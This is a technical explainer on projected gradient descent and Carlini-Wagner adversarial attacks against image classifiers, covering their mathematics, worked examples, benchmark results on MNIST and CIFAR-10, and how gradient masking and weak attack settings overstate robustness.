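# Projected Gradient Descent and Carlini-Wagner Attacks as Benchmarks for Adversarial Robustness

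## What an adversarial attack measures

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning model to make the model get it wrong. The two best-known attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. Both became prominent in 2016 and 2017 through work on image classifiers, and they have since been the usual tests of claims that a model resists such changes. The result is usually reported as the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Many of these figures have turned out to be far too high. Knowing what an attack computes and what its failure can establish helps explain how this happens.

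### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in pixel intensities and puts out one label from a fixed set. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the image is a vector x with one entry per pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 entries, and a colour image has three per pixel. The network's layers turn x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and a last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

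probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the most probable class, which is always the one with the largest logit.

The loss, L, is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, if the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.41; if its probability fell to 0.3, the loss would rise to 1.2. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that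 value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how steeply. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

Three labelled image datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has larger pictures and, in its standard form, 1,000 classes.

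### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It means an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, credits Biggio, Corona and colleagues with independently discovering in the same year that gradients can be used to find such inputs. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), is a 2013 conference paper that went online later, and it mainly concerned malware hidden in PDF files. Researchers had already shown by 2004 how to get messages past simple spam filters. The finding about deep networks drew more attention because the altered photographs looked unchanged to people.

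An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, so its difficulty depends on that label. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for each of their attacks with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Targeting every wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses, even though an untargeted attack should be easier.

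"Slightly" needs a measure, and the field mostly uses three, all of them norms of the difference between the original image x and the altered image x′. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares and take the root. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others changed as well. The norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, as a 28-by-28 greyscale image shows:

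| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel shifts by 8/255 | 784 | 0.88 | 0.031 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. A common budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. The denominator is 255 because 8-bit images store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3 percent of the full range, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values.

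Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the dataset. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that people can often still read an MNIST digit after L∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, measuring robustness is meaningless because the attacker can turn any image a uniform grey.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. Carlini and colleagues also concede that attackers bound by a norm do not fully match real-world threats. They defend the norms because a precise limit makes robustness well defined, and because a model that fails within such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. But a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a rotated image.

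### What the attacker knows

The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, which specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge and how much they may change the input. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights and to any defence around it. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Usage has been loose between these extremes, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of several defences, criticised papers for using the same terms for different assumptions. It also proposed that a compelling threat model should, at minimum, let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the model.

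White-box tests assume the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, although few real attackers do. There are two reasons to test this way. First, cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, because designs leak (Kerckhoffs' principle). Second, robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

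Transfer attacks show that keeping a model secret may give little protection. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a model they have full access to, then uses them on another. This often works even if the two models differ in architecture and training data. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF classifiers. They labelled 100 files with the target's outputs, trained a substitute on them, and attacked the substitute. The target had been trained on five times as many files. The resulting adversarial files evaded the target only slightly less often than files built with full knowledge of it.

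An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because a researcher with access to every weight of a model can still run a standard attack with default settings that earlier researchers tuned on other models. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

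### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget, while clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly on unaltered images. Another measure of robustness is the mean or median distance an image has to move before the predicted label changes.

Ideally, robust accuracy would reflect the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the measured distance would be that of the smallest change that causes an error. Random trials are a poor way to find these worst cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault. An attack uses gradients to search far more efficiently, but it can still miss adversarial examples. If it finds one, that proves the model can fail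 on that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and check. If it finds none, there may be none to find, or the search may have stopped too early, followed a useless gradient or started in the wrong place. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. The measured distance is also an upper bound, since a closer adversarial example may exist.

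In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because of a weakness in the attack, and a tester who stopped there could have recommended them on security grounds. Far from the boundary between malicious and harmless files, the network's output was nearly flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the file towards regions where harmless files are common. With this term, the attack easily evaded the same networks under the same limit on additions.

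Certification proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given image. The share of images that have such a proof and are correctly labeled by the model is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 test images and a certification method proves 35 others safe, the robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 35 and 60 percent. The remaining 25 images are undecided, and a stronger attack or a better proof technique would narrow the gap.

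Proofs would be better evidence than attacks if they were easier to get. NIST describes two main routes. Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic directly, but the computation it needs grows so quickly that it is mostly impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. It scales to ImageNet and gives provable robustness in the L2 norm, though typically for only some of the test images and with a loss of accuracy. Each new image also needs its own certificate. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best defences without proofs had estimated robustness orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could certify, but those estimates came from attacks.

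### The L-BFGS attack and the fast gradient sign method

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues looks for the closest image x′ that receives a chosen wrong label t. Stated like that, the problem is very hard to solve, because the condition on the label is all or nothing. They replaced the condition with a loss that falls smoothly as the network moves towards t, and minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + L(x′, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

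The first term keeps the new image near the old one, the second pulls it towards the wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance. If c is too large, the image hardly moves and keeps its label. If c is too small, the label changes but the image moves further than it needed to. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c and keeps the closest image that fools the network. It is called L-BFGS after the general-purpose optimisation routine that does the minimising. The repetition made it too slow at the time for researchers to generate adversarial examples in bulk and train on them.

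Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up closeness for speed. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The targeted version replaces y with a wrong label t and changes the plus to a minus, because the goal is to lower the loss for t.

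The formula follows from treating the network as if it were linear. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. If no pixel may change by more than ε, an attacker raises the score most by changing each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 8/255, that is about 25 times m, even though each pixel changes by only about 3 percent of its range. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel out. The increase grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist.

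On MNIST, with the large budget of 0.25, FGSM drove the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent. Training a deeper network of the same kind on FGSM examples reduced the error rate under the same attack to 17.9 percent. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 82.1 percent, since FGSM is a weak attack and a stronger one could find more errors. A deep network's loss is nonlinear between x and x′, so one long step along the initial gradient can miss errors within the budget. Training on FGSM examples can also produce a network whose gradient near each image points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, so FGSM fails even though adversarial examples remain. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later wrote that FGSM was never meant to be a strong test of robustness.

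PGD sets a limit ε in advance and takes many small steps to raise the loss as much as possible within it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard fixed-budget attack. CW is a minimum-norm attack, like L-BFGS before it, and tries to find the smallest change that causes an error.

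## How the PGD attack works, and the models it was first used to test

Mądry and colleagues treated attacking a network and defending it as two halves of one problem. A good defence, on this view, is a set of weights θ that keeps the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every image. Training should therefore solve

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

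where δ is the change to the image, S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem. Statisticians have studied problems of this min-max form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

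The formula defines the aim of a defence exactly. If the largest cross-entropy loss within the budget is below 0.69, the correct class always keeps more than half of the probability, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the image changes, so an attack can only approximate it.

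### The algorithm

For an L∞ budget of ε, PGD repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. A full run goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
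3. Project: move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit.
4. Clip every value to the valid range, 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from other random images, and count the original as broken if any run changes its label.

The name is slightly misleading, since the attack climbs the loss. It is gradient descent on the loss with its sign reversed.

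Projection works differently in the two common norms. In the L∞ norm, the attack clips each pixel separately, so with a budget of 8, a pixel value that started at 120 and has reached 131 goes back to 128. In the L2 norm, the attack shrinks the whole perturbation, multiplying every entry by ε/d if the perturbation's length d exceeds the budget ε. For example, a two-pixel perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. With a budget of 0.25, the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2), while the L∞ projection cuts both entries to 0.25.

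The step also depends on the norm used to measure its length. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe PGD as steepest ascent, meaning that each step goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. Under the L∞ norm, that direction is the sign of the gradient, so all pixels move equally far. Under the L2 norm, it is the gradient divided by its own length, so pixels with larger gradients move further.

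Clipping keeps each pixel of the perturbed image within the valid range of 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 250 can rise to 255 but not to 258. Clipping moves any out-of-range value closer to the original, so the image stays within the budget.

Most of the PGD attack had been published a year before Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after they are printed and photographed. One of the attacks it used, the basic iterative method, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step and clipped the result each time. It started from the unaltered image, changed each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale, and ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for a budget of ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues ran the same update from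 many random starting points and built their training method on it. Many later papers use "basic iterative method" and "PGD" as names for the same attack.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the loss depends on the changes δ₁ and δ₂ to them as

L = δ₁ − 0.5·δ₂ + 20·δ₁·δ₂, with each change between −0.1 and 0.1.

The gradient is (1 + 20·δ₂, −0.5 + 20·δ₁). At the unaltered image it is (1, −0.5), so FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second, each by the full budget. It lands on (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is −0.05, lower than the starting loss of 0. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but the product term, which is negligible there, outweighs the other terms at the edge of the budget.

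PGD with a step of 0.04 begins in the same direction and then corrects itself:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After the first step the gradient is (0.2, 0.3), so the second pixel changes direction. At step 3 the first pixel would reach 0.12, so the projection sets it back to 0.10. The final loss of 0.25 is the highest possible within the budget.

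The step size matters even in this tiny problem. With a step of 0.1, PGD moves from zero to (0.1, −0.1), where the gradient sends it back to zero, and this cycle repeats forever. With a step of 0.001, twenty steps take it only to (0.02, −0.02), where the loss is 0.022.

The starting point also matters. From (−0.06, −0.06) the gradient is (−0.2, −1.7), and one step of 0.04 takes both pixels to −0.1. The loss there is 0.15, and the gradient still points outwards, so the projection returns the image to the same corner after every further step. If the model errs once the loss passes 0.2, this run misses an adversarial example that exists. More steps would not help, but another start probably would. With very small steps, about 38 percent of random starts end in the wrong corner, so three starts all fail only about 6 percent of the time.

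### The restart experiment and the conjecture

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and its loss could have many local maxima of very different heights. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget, and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. But the final losses for any one image were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD, though the losses on the latter were far lower.

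From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that withstood it would withstand every other first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only be secure against attackers with realistic computing power. They argued that security against first-order attacks would cover every attack then in use, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, but expected first-order methods to have trouble finding them.

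The experiment doesn't fully support the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used the same update and the same loss, so their agreement shows that the starting point has little effect on the loss PGD reaches, but not that a different gradient method would reach the same loss. The runs also measured loss, while robust accuracy depends on whether the predicted label changes, and for an image near the threshold a tiny difference in loss can determine that. The shape of the loss curve is also a poor guide to robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves.

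### Adversarial training and the two models

If PGD comes close to solving the attacker's problem, a trainer can also use it to lower the loss on worst-case images. In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, replaces the images with the results, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Danskin's theorem supports this method by showing that, for smooth functions, changing the weights to lower the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but in practice the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

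The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 95.1 percent of FGSM images and 90.3 percent of clean ones. It got none right when attacked with seven steps of PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them. The network also has to be large, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

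The two models that came out of this work became standard targets. The MNIST network trained against 40 PGD steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are the main results, in percent of test images classified correctly:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
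| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |
| PGD on the margin loss | 94.0 | 46.8 |
| Strongest transfer attack | 95.4 | 64.2 |

The margin loss, which the CW attack uses as its objective, is based on the difference between two logits. It did slightly worse than cross-entropy on both models.

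With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2 percent accuracy on clean images but 3.5 percent under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy by more than forty. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The MNIST column shows how much the attack's settings matter. A single run of 100 steps left the model with 91.8 percent accuracy, and twenty restarts lowered that to 89.3 percent. The restarts exposed errors on another 2.5 percent of the test images, even though the final losses may have clustered tightly.

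### What later attacks found

Mądry and colleagues invited others to find stronger attacks through two public contests, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They trained new copies of the two models for these contests, so the starting figures differ slightly from those in the paper. They kept the weights secret at first, then released them and maintained leaderboards of white-box attacks.

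On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 47.04 percent under one run of 20-step PGD and 45.21 percent with ten restarts. By August 2018 a new attack had lowered it to 44.71 percent. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues then lowered it to 44.03 percent with the MultiTargeted attack, described in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). A single run had therefore overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least three points, and restarts alone removed more than half of that error.

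MultiTargeted is PGD that targets a different wrong class at each restart, raising the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's logit. This avoids a failure that can occur even with linear classifiers. If an image can be pushed over the boundary only towards class B, but the random start lies where class A scores higher than B, PGD on the margin loss moves towards A and reaches the edge of the perturbation budget without causing a misclassification. Gowal and colleagues simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16 percent of the time, while MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find it. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

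The MNIST leaderboard ran for longer, and its best entries differ by very little:

| Attack on the MNIST contest model | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run (2017) | 92.52 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts (2017) | 89.62 |
| MultiTargeted (2019) | 88.36 |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients (2020) | 88.25 |
| Guided Local Attack, the best entry (2021) | 88.00 |

The contest closed to new entries in May 2022. Gowal and colleagues also showed that ordinary PGD could reach 88.21 percent with careful tuning, which is 21 images short of the best result in four years of attempts on the 10,000-image test set.

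For these two models and the L∞ norm, the conjecture was roughly right about PGD as a family of attacks, but wrong about PGD with the usual settings. Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of cross-entropy loss, sign steps and a fixed step size of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. They usually started with the margin loss, a shrinking step size and Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by its recent gradients, and they still retuned for each model. Researchers have nevertheless kept using fixed settings. In a 2026 evaluation, Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three restarts, and described that step size as common practice.

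The claim about losses is also false if taken strictly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attacked both of the 2017 models with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. This version reached higher losses than PGD with any of seven fixed step sizes, even when the fixed-step runs had 1,000 steps. The choice of loss function can also make PGD miss errors. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested a more recent CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 47.14 percent when PGD used cross-entropy, 46.62 percent when it used the margin loss, and 44.56 percent when it switched between the two during a run. These variants are all first-order attacks, and they all beat ordinary PGD, but by a few points at most.

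Most other defences of the period lost far more than that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* measured 47 percent accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 model, in line with the original result, and found no sign that misleading gradients had weakened the attack. Croce and Hein still listed adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Later researchers improved on the model with larger networks and millions of synthetic training images. Entries from 2023 and 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, keep about 67 to 69 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44 percent for the 2017 model.

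### The MNIST model under the L2 norm

Mądry and colleagues had trained both models against L∞ changes only, but they also attacked them with PGD under an L2 limit. The MNIST model seemed to do very well, keeping good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. The team took this as a sign that its robustness extended beyond L∞ changes.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the released model with a wider range of attacks, including the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. The original L2 results implied that changing an image's label took a median distance of more than 5,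 but the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4. An ordinary network with no defence had a median of 1.1 under all L2 attacks combined, so adversarial training had added very little L2 robustness. At a fixed L2 budget of 1.5, the model's accuracy was 88 percent against iterated gradient steps but 37 percent against the Boundary Attack. The model was also easier to fool than the undefended network when attacks were measured by the number of pixels changed, with a median of 4 pixels compared with 9. Its L∞ result held up, with 88 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

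The cause lies in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had shrunk to a threshold filter, which outputs zero for any pixel below some value and rises in proportion above it. Tramèr and Boneh explained how this affects attacks. The thresholds are at about 0.3 and 0.7, and nearly all MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filters stay off, which is a real defence against that attacker. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels and push them well past 0.3, which switches the filters on and changes the label. But the loss stays flat until pixels pass the threshold, then changes abruptly. At a black pixel the gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate which pixels to raise.

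This is gradient masking, and it defeated both of the standard attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network of the same design on L∞ perturbations and another on L2 perturbations, then attacked both with an L2 budget of 2. These are the percentages of 1,000 test images that each still classified correctly:

| Trained on | PGD | CW | Boundary Attack | Worst of the three for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
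| L∞ perturbations | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 perturbations | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

Anyone who compared the two networks with PGD and CW alone would have chosen the wrong one. Both attacks follow gradients, so they fail for the same reason, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The Boundary Attack was the weakest of the three on the network with real L2 robustness and by far the strongest on the other. This reversal reveals the masking.

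The Boundary Attack is not a first-order attack, so its success is consistent with the conjecture as worded, but it contradicts the security argument that Mądry and colleagues built on the conjecture. They had expected attackers without gradients to be weaker than PGD, and here such an attacker was much stronger. Some researchers said the model had overfitted to the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh thought that somewhat unfair, because the model did exactly what it was trained to do.

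MNIST's nearly black-and-white images also make the L∞ problem unusually easy. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pixel that was fully black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rounding alone made an ordinary network about as robust as the adversarially trained model. Schott and colleagues found a median adversarial distance of 0.34 in L∞ for both networks, but at the standard budget of 0.3, the rounding network was only 64 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for the adversarially trained one. Mądry and colleagues had tried to build the features of their robust model into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

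Training on more norms did not remove the gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), using whichever attack did the most damage to each image. The network learned the same threshold filters. Its accuracy was 75.7 percent under L2 PGD but 59.7 percent under the Boundary Attack, and it classified only 52.4 percent of images correctly under every attack in all three norms. The network had lowered its training loss partly by making the attack fail, although researchers had believed that training against an attack as strong as PGD would prevent gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found masked gradients in networks trained this way. Networks trained with its own method had fewer threshold filters and were more robust to attacks that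 do not use gradients.

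## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works

The CW attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a model give it a chosen wrong label. Unlike PGD, it has no budget limiting the size of the change, and its result is the distance between the original and altered images. Carlini and Wagner designed versions for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms, and used them to break defensive distillation, a defence that had withstood earlier attacks. The L2 version is the simplest, and the other two reuse most of its parts.

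### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image x and a target label t, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂², where the network labels x + δ as t and every pixel value of x + δ is between 0 and 1.

As in L-BFGS, a penalty replaces the all-or-nothing condition on the label. Carlini and Wagner use an objective function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network chooses t, and add it to the distance:

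minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The constant c multiplies the penalty here, whereas in L-BFGS it multiplies the distance. A larger c therefore gives more weight to producing the wrong label. The remaining steps are to choose f and find a good c.

### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random MNIST cases, trying 20 values of c for each case and taking 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The table gives the results for random targets. In it, pₜ and zₜ are the target's probability and logit, and p* and z* are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. A plus sign after a bracket means negative values become zero, and softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of this.

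| | Objective | Mean L2 distance | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100 |
| f₂ | (p* − pₜ)⁺ | 3.22 | 44 |
| f₃ | softplus(p* − pₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44 |
| f₄ | (0.5 − pₜ)⁺ | 4.03 | 55 |
| f₅ | −log(2pₜ) | 3.58 | 100 |
| f₆ | (z* − zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 | 100 |
| f₇ | softplus(z* − zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100 |

The entry for f₅ is a guess at the intended formula, because the printed one, −log(2pₜ − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The means cover only successful attacks, so the low mean for f₂ excludes the 56 percent of cases where the attack failed.

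The best objective was f₆, the difference between two logits. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, although it never failed in their results, unlike f₂, f₃ and f₄. The adversarial examples found with cross-entropy were 25 to 29 percent farther from the original inputs than those found with f₆, depending on whether the target was easy, random or hard.

### Why a flat gradient spoils the search

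Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by following the network's output along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target's logit rises almost linearly along this line. The softmax turns this into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. They measured an average gradient of f₁ of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

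No single c works both at the start of such a path and near the boundary. To move the image away from its starting point, c has to be roughly the inverse of the gradient there, or about a million. Near the boundary the gradient is about half a million times larger, so with the same c the penalty far outweighs the distance term. The search then moves in whichever direction reduces f fastest and ends up further from the original than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f₄ needed an average c of 10⁶. A logit's gradient is fairly steady along the whole path, so one moderate c can work throughout.

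The measured gradients fit the cross-entropy of the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of that loss with respect to the correct class's lead is about 2⁻²⁰ when the lead is 14 logits and 2⁻¹ when the logits are equal. The gradient of the target class's cross-entropy instead starts near 1 and shrinks as the target gains probability. The formula for f₁ uses the target's loss, but the explanation beneath it uses the correct class's loss, so it is unclear which one Carlini and Wagner tested. f₅ did almost as well as the logit objectives, and if the guess about f₅ is right, it is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant. The experiment is therefore good evidence against objectives whose gradients start near zero, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy in general.

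### The margin loss and confidence

The final attack uses f₆ with one addition, the confidence parameter κ:

f(x′) = max( z* − zₜ, −κ )

Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct and the second is the target. The margin loss is then 2 − 1 = 1. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero when the target's logit equals the correct class's, and raising the target's logit further does not lower it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that from then on the search only reduces the distance to the original image. The image moves back towards the original until the target is about to lose its lead, so it ends up at the decision boundary.

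A positive κ requires the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. This takes a larger change to the image, but the result is more likely to fool another model as well. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate rose linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100 percent. These values apply only to networks with logits of a similar size, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its predicted labels unchanged but makes a margin of 20 much easier to reach.

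### A worked example

Take a two-class model of a two-pixel image, with both pixels far enough from black and white that the valid range doesn't matter. The correct class leads by 1 logit, and the lead falls with gradient (3, 4):

lead = 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

The gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving in the direction (3, 4) reduces the lead fastest, by 5 logits per unit of distance. The nearest error is therefore at distance 1/5 = 0.2, at δ = (0.12, 0.16).

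After moving a distance r in that direction, the penalty form has the value r² + c · max(1 − 5r, 0). Until the lead is gone, the distance term pulls back with strength 2r and the penalty pushes forward with strength 5c. The two balance at r = 2.5c. The search reaches the boundary only if 2.5c is at least 0.2, which means that c must be at least 0.08:

| c | Search stops at | Lead left | Error found? |
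|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.875 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes, at the boundary |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes, at the boundary |

At c = 0.01 the attack fails even though an adversarial example exists at 0.2. A tester who tried only c = 0.01 would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

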